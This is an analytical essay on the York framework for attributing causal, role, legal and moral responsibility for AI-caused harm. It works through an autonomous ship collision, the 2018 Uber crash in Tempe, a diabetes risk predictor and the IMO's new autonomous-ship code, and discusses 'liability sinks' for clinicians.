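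The answer depends partly on how one describes what the manufacturer had to foresee. It could easily foresee that the classifier would sometimes fail, but the particular combination of salt, rain and an awkward angle would have been much harder to predict. The manufacturer might also have relied on the other sensors, since salt on a camera lens does not affect the radar, and a ship can steer clear of an object that it cannot classify. In the 2024 version, the sensors failed to detect the other vessel. In the journal version, the classifier fails instead, which illustrates underspecification better but leaves it unclear why the ship did not avoid the unidentified object anyway. If the ship's designers made avoidance depend on a conclusive classification, that decision was probably a cause of the collision and should be shown separately in the diagram.

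The table brings together the results of all four stages. "Possible" means that Porter and colleagues suggest the attribution without examining it in detail.

| Actor | Causal | Role | Liability | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance system | Failed to classify and avoid the vessel | Tasks only | None | None |
| Remote operator | Sent no signal | Legal duty to follow the regulations | Possible | Not for the missing signal; perhaps for not raising an alarm |
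| Communications provider | Lost the link | Legal duty to provide an adequate service | Possible | Possible |
| Owner | Neglected the cameras | Legal duty to inspect and maintain them | Possible, including criminal offences | Plausible |
| Ship's manufacturer | Approved the system | Legal duties as a producer | Assumed successful product claim | Plausible if it could have foreseen the danger |
| Sensor manufacturer | May have supplied unsuitable cameras | Legal duty to allow for conditions at sea | Possible | Possible |
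| Technology company | Supplied the system that failed | Legal duties as a producer | Possible | Possible |

### Objections to the method

The most serious weakness is that Porter and colleagues assume the legal duties instead of deriving them. The liability stage depends on these duties, and in a real case the parties might well dispute them. Some clearly come from laws the paper cites, such as the operator's duty under the collision regulations. But the paper identifies no rule on how reliable an obstacle classifier must be, and the technology company's liability depends heavily on that. Investigators using the method must list the duties, but Porter and colleagues don't explain how to find them.

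The diagrams in the journal version also leave out regulators, legislators and certification bodies to save space, although the 2024 version included local and international maritime regulators. This omission is awkward because the method is meant to reveal less visible actors. The ship could sail autonomously only where regulators had agreed, so their approval may well have been a cause of the collision. Porter and colleagues say that regulators may need to clarify how much uncertainty is acceptable in such a system.

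The notation is also ambiguous, because the role label replaces the causal one when an actor has both a causal arrow and a role. Someone can have a duty to prevent something without having helped to cause it, so a person who sees only the later diagram cannot tell whether the actor was a cause. The operator's arrow to Action 1, for instance, represents only a role. Porter and colleagues made this choice for lack of space, and they suggest drawing a separate line in a different colour for each sense of responsibility.

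The moral diagram has many dashed arrows but leads to few conclusions. An investigator who followed the method might end up with half a dozen candidates to hold responsible, rather than none, and no way to choose between them. Porter and colleagues expect responsibility to be spread among many actors and suggest that users of the method might give more weight to those who had more control, but they do not explain how to measure control.

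The general reply in "Unravelling Responsibility for AI" is that the model is deliberately simple. Real cases will be more complicated and ambiguous, but people who want to assign responsibility for AI need a starting point, and the criteria and conditions can help them say exactly what is unclear. This is a good answer to the complaint that the diagrams are incomplete, since users can add regulators or redraw the arrows. It is a weaker answer to the problem of duties, because an investigator who assumes the wrong duties will draw a diagram that shows the wrong liabilities.

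### Does the new code for autonomous ships supply the missing duties?

Since the paper appeared, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The code took effect on July 1, 2026, and its text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remote functions, and their remote operation centres, where the national authority considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient, so it could apply to the ship in the York case.

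The code has chapters on most of the things that went wrong, including maintenance, connectivity, remote operations, navigation and alerts. It also introduces concepts that would make some of the assumed duties more precise. An "operational envelope" describes a ship's capabilities and limits. If the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it enters a "fallback state" that its designers defined in advance. An investigator could therefore ask whether the envelope allowed for a lost link and badly degraded cameras, and whether the ship had a suitable fallback state. Those questions are easier to answer than whether the engineers had made the system as safe as possible.

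Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). Porter and colleagues do not mention a master. Adding one to the York diagrams would give an investigator another role to examine and raise the question of whether a master on shore could do any more than the operator after the link failed.

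The IMO code also uses the word "responsible", defining an "agent" as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". In the York framework, for software this can only mean having a task. A reader who took the definition to mean more might wrongly conclude that a ship's software could answer for a collision.

The code is not yet mandatory, however. It invites governments to put its provisions into effect but does not itself impose legal duties on owners or manufacturers. A government could require compliance before it lets a ship sail autonomously, and a court might treat the code as evidence of what a reasonable owner or manufacturer would do. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Until then, an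 investigator who applies the York method to a real collision will have to look to national law and contracts for many of the duties that Porter and colleagues assumed.

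## Where has the framework been used, and what did it show?

Besides their hypothetical ship collision, Porter and colleagues used two real running examples in the 2023 preprint, a fatal crash involving an Uber test car and a system York researchers are developing to predict complications of diabetes. Philippa Ryan, the framework paper's second author, has since led two more detailed studies of these examples.

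### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had adapted the car from a Volvo. Porter and colleagues described the crash in 2023, relying on the US National Transportation Safety Board's report. The car detected a moving object but kept changing its classification of it. Each change deleted the record of the object's movement, so the car could not predict that Herzberg would cross its path.

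A safety driver sat in the car to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was not looking at the road. The car warned her only about a second before the impact. The Volvo's own automatic braking system would have prevented the collision, but Uber employees had switched it off to avoid possible radar interference. Uber had also stopped putting a second safety driver in its test cars.

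Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil claim by Herzberg's family without admitting liability. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, set out what had contributed to the crash and what the legal consequences were:

| Contribution to the crash | Actor | Legal outcome |
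|---|---|---|
| Did not pay attention to the road | Safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Did little to monitor the driver's attention | Uber | Not tested in court |
| Analysed the risks of its test cars inadequately | Uber | Not tested in court |
| Switched off automatic braking | Uber | Not tested in court |
| Lacked a safety culture | Uber | Not tested in court |
| Provided little oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | None |
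| Crossed the road illegally | Pedestrian | None |

Uber made four of the seven contributions, and no court examined any of them. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions about civil liability for AI.

### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

A *liability sink* is a person, usually the nearest operator, who absorbs legal liability for a wider system failure, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Porter and colleagues give the Uber safety driver as a real example. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the moral blame for such a failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

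The Uber safety driver is an imperfect example because, as Porter and colleagues accept, she was at fault. The ship's remote operator could not send a signal once the link had failed, but the safety driver could have watched the road and knew that this was her job. She probably meets the York conditions for moral accountability. If the outcome was unjust, it was because Uber was not charged, rather than because she was. Any injustice was also confined to criminal law, since Uber settled the family's civil claim.

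Tesla drivers are a clearer example. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, point out that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. A driver cannot safely take over in that time, but would probably still be liable in a country such as the UK, where liability for road accidents depends on fault.

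Lawton and colleagues are mainly concerned with doctors. In the usual design, an AI system recommends a treatment, and the clinician either accepts it or makes her own decision. She may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, but under NHS guidance she must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

A harmed patient also has practical reasons to sue the clinician rather than the software company. Product liability claims are expensive because the patient has to prove that the product was defective, and Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not appear to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The clinician's employer is vicariously liable for her negligence, so the patient can expect to get paid. This makes the metaphor slightly misleading, because the hospital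 may bear the cost while the clinician is found at fault and suffers the distress that goes with it.

Lawton and colleagues suggest redesigning the system to predict the effects of each treatment option instead of recommending one. The clinician and patient could then choose together. The clinician would still be liable for her decision, but she would have more control over it and understand it better.

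The same group later compared six designs, including the usual one, in mock consultations about diabetes and childbirth (63 in total, according to the University of York's *Doctor Says No*). Real doctors met actors playing patients, and the researchers simulated the AI without telling the doctors until afterwards. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that all the doctors and actors agreed the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Their agreement is good evidence of what people expect, but not of what a court would decide.

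In the interview study *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 professionals worried about the legal implications of *not* following an AI recommendation. Two thought that AI tools could protect them by helping them document the reasons for a decision.

### Resources, relations and guidewords

Ryan and colleagues extended the York notation to show how one actor's failure can add to another's burden. They borrowed much of the extension from earlier methods for modelling the responsibilities of people who operate safety-critical systems. It adds *resources*, such as a warning, a dataset or a software library, and several relations:

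- **Uses:** an actor uses a resource or an occurrence, as the safety driver uses the car's warning.
- **Subordinate to:** one element is under another's authority, as Uber was under the regulator's.
- **Acts as:** one actor or element takes the place of another.
- **Association:** two elements have some other, unspecified connection.

An analyst first draws the roles as planned, then uses *guidewords* to consider how each one could fail or did fail. Safety engineers use such words to find technical hazards, and Ryan and colleagues adapted them to responsibilities. For "missing", the analyst asks whether anyone performs a task, and for "overloaded", whether someone has too many tasks or one that is too difficult. Other guidewords include "insufficient", "misassigned", "duplicated", "late" and "incorrect".

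In the first Tempe diagram, an arrow marks the car's role-responsibility for warning of a collision. In the second, the arrow marks its causal responsibility for a late warning. Because the driver uses the warning, the second diagram also shows that the delay left her less time to react. A list of causes would include both her inattention and the late warning, but it might not show that the late warning made her inattention more dangerous.

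### Can pressure excuse a company?

In their 2024 study, Ryan and colleagues considered Uber morally responsible, in the sense of attributability, for its poor safety culture but, surprisingly, only *causally* responsible for its inadequate risk analysis. They cited Carl Macrae, who found that people at Uber feared for the organisation's existence, faced pressure to deliver and felt unable to raise safety concerns. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the inadequate analysis was "possibly not voluntary".

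This reasoning may excuse some employees, but it is a poor excuse for the company. An engineer who feared losing her job had less freedom than the managers who set her deadlines. Uber could have delayed its road tests until it had analysed the risks properly. A company that takes a risk because it fears commercial failure still chooses to take it. If internal pressure were an excuse, a company could reduce its responsibility by treating its staff worse. Accepting the excuse is also inconsistent with holding Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, as Ryan and colleagues do, because discouraging staff from speaking up is part of that culture.

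Pressure from outside an institution is more likely to count as an excuse, such as when a government orders a company to do something or a parent company threatens to close a division. The Advanced Technologies Group belonged to Uber, so if the pressure came from Uber's leadership, the group might have been less responsible. But that would shift responsibility to the leadership, and the threat of closure would still leave the group more choice than duress normally does.

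The next version, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2025), largely corrects the mistake. It treats Uber as morally *answerable*, meaning it is reasonable to ask the company to justify what it did. It now treats pressure as something individual employees might cite in their own defence.

In this version, Ryan and colleagues replaced both attributability and accountability with answerability, partly because discussions with practitioners suggested that the older terms could be too condemning for a profession that wants people to report mistakes without fear. But answerability is close to what the York framework calls attributability, so the new diagrams have no label for deserving blame. The driver and Uber both appear as answerable, and the diagram no longer shows whether one of them is taking blame that the other deserves, which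 is what someone looking for a moral crumple zone needs to know.

### Preventing harm from the diabetes predictor

The diabetes system estimates whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of developing a related condition, or of having an event such as a heart attack, within six months. In the earlier example, this system wrongly rated a man as low-risk before his heart attack. In the full 2023 scenario, the rating is wrong because the training data over-represents people who have had diabetes for a long time, and he was diagnosed only last year. The clinician's own examination suggests that he may be at high risk of dangerously high blood pressure. But he exaggerates how much he has improved his diet and exercise, which gives the clinician a second misleading reason not to prescribe medication, and he does not keep up the changes.

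In this scenario, the patient is one of the causes, which an investigator who looked only at the doctor and the software might miss. The scenario also shows a limit to the redesign Lawton and colleagues propose. This system does not recommend a treatment, but its prediction still leads the clinician away from her own, more accurate judgement.

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues used the system to show how the method could work before any harm occurs. They mapped the clinics that keep patient records, the suppliers of software tools, the AI developer, the regulators, the clinician and the patient. They then used the guidewords to look for problems and proposed a remedy for each:

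| Possible problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how reliable the software tools are | Add a task of checking them |
| The training data is unbalanced or incomplete | Assess its quality and compensate where possible |
| A prediction is wrong or conflicts with the clinician's view | Use the system's explanation, talk to the patient and give priority to clinical expertise |
| The explanation adds little | Talk to the patient and give priority to clinical expertise |

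The first two remedies give useful work to people who can act before the clinician sees a patient, but the other two fall largely on the clinician. Ryan and colleagues warned that the extra tasks could overload her, lengthen consultations and increase her burden of risk. Their analysis found a potential liability sink that its own remedies had helped to create. One remedy is also doubtful by the analysis's own reasoning, because it relies on explanations that may add little. A developer could instead withhold predictions for patients whom the training data represents poorly, which would protect the clinician without giving her more to check.

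The 2025 study examines biased data in more detail. The researchers had about 20 times as many records from patients with low deprivation as from patients with high deprivation. About 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the others. Clinics keep these records to treat patients, so nobody had the job of collecting balanced training data. A single missed test also makes almost no difference to the whole dataset, so it would be hard to hold any one clinician responsible for the bias.

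Ryan and colleagues respond by adding the task of compensating for bias and giving it to the AI developer, who has the skills to estimate the missing values. This is sensible, but estimating missing values in existing records does less to address the problem that few deprived patients have records at all. The developer would have to disclose the remaining risk in the safety case, which would also alert clinicians to it. But a clinician who knows that a prediction is less reliable still doesn't know what the correct prediction is, and Ryan and colleagues accept that she could remain a liability sink.

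They also say that the system's opacity makes it impossible to establish an unequivocal causal link between problems in the training data and poor predictions. The 2023 scenario avoided this difficulty by stating why the prediction was wrong. A real investigator might be able to show that the data made errors more likely for patients like this one, but not that it caused this particular error. The arrow from the data to the heart attack would then be uncertain, as would any liability that depended on it.

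### Has anyone else used the framework?

Porter and colleagues intend the framework for safety engineers, researchers, company and public officials, teachers and students. They and their York colleagues produced the detailed applications to the ship, the Uber crash and the diabetes predictor. It is unclear whether regulators, companies or teachers elsewhere have used the notation, or whether anyone has published a sustained criticism of it.

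Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects doctors and other healthcare professionals, adopted the term "liability sink" in its campaign to change British law. In *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), it urges the government to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability. The Department of Health and Social Care promised to review the recommendations and said that NHS Resolution was drafting guidance on AI and liability, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

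The York research has influenced Medical Protection, but this influence is not independent, because the York study of mock consultations that Medical Protection cites was funded by its own foundation. Medical Protection has taken up the York researchers' concern about clinicians, but not the four senses of responsibility or the diagrams. Strict liability would not be a complete solution, because patients would still have to prove a defect unless the law also made that easier.

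Phillips (2026), a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, is more cautious about the proposal. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* argues that negligence law can consider everyone in the supply chain and divide the blame. For example, a court could find fault with a hospital that deployed a tool carelessly and with a manufacturer that made inaccurate claims about it. Dividing blame this way is closer to how the York method spreads responsibility among actors. But Phillips acknowledges that without court decisions on medical AI, nobody yet knows what standard of care doctors, hospitals and manufacturers will have to meet.

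Agents built on language models would be a harder test. Ryan and colleagues set general-purpose models aside in 2025, and other researchers have used different concepts to study such agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent into a language model, its tools and a "wrapper", the software that coordinates them. It holds the wrapper responsible for deciding whether to follow the model's suggestions and for rejecting false results from the tools. The York framework could treat these responsibilities only as tasks, so an investigator would then ask who designed and deployed the wrapper. The diagram would need three AI actors instead of one, and the "uses" relation could connect them.

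*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) starts from the legal relationship between a principal and an agent who acts for them. Both have to agree to this relationship, which current AI agents cannot genuinely do. The paper recommends that providers and users agree by contract how to divide liability. York diagrams could show the duties this contract creates, but the contract would not normally give rights to an injured third party.

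### Do the diagrams improve people's judgements?

In 2025, Ryan and colleagues reported positive initial feedback from experts, but said a formal study with safety practitioners, or a trial on a real safety case, would still be valuable. Such a study could give two groups the same accident report, ask only one to draw the diagrams, and compare how many relevant duties each group found and how much its members agreed. Without a test like this, there is no good evidence that the notation makes judgements better or more consistent. The mock consultations compared designs for medical AI, not ways of assigning responsibility, so they do not provide that evidence.

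Largely the same researchers carried out the two studies of the Uber crash, mostly from the same reports, and in the second they changed their conclusion about the company's risk analysis. The diagrams made the change easy to find, but they had not prevented the original mistake. Both studies list clearer criteria for moral responsibility as future work.

Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, at Southampton and two Dutch universities, hope to make such judgements more precise. In *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (2022), they propose formal models that computers could use to calculate degrees of responsibility. They want both AI systems and the people who design and govern them to reason with these models. In one example, only one of three software agents can update a value, so it has full responsibility for the task and nobody can correct the problem if it fails. Sharing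 the task between two agents is less efficient but makes the system more resilient, and a lower degree of responsibility for each agent would reflect this.

This approach could provide the measure of causal contribution that the York framework lacks. But Yazdanpanah and colleagues set out a research agenda, not a finished method, and the answers would depend on the definition chosen. One definition they discuss is based on an agent's capacity to avoid an outcome. Neither of the two assassins who shoot the same victim could have avoided the outcome alone, yet both are responsible under the York conditions. The calculation would not have settled the Uber question either, because someone would first have had to decide whether commercial pressure had left the company with a choice.
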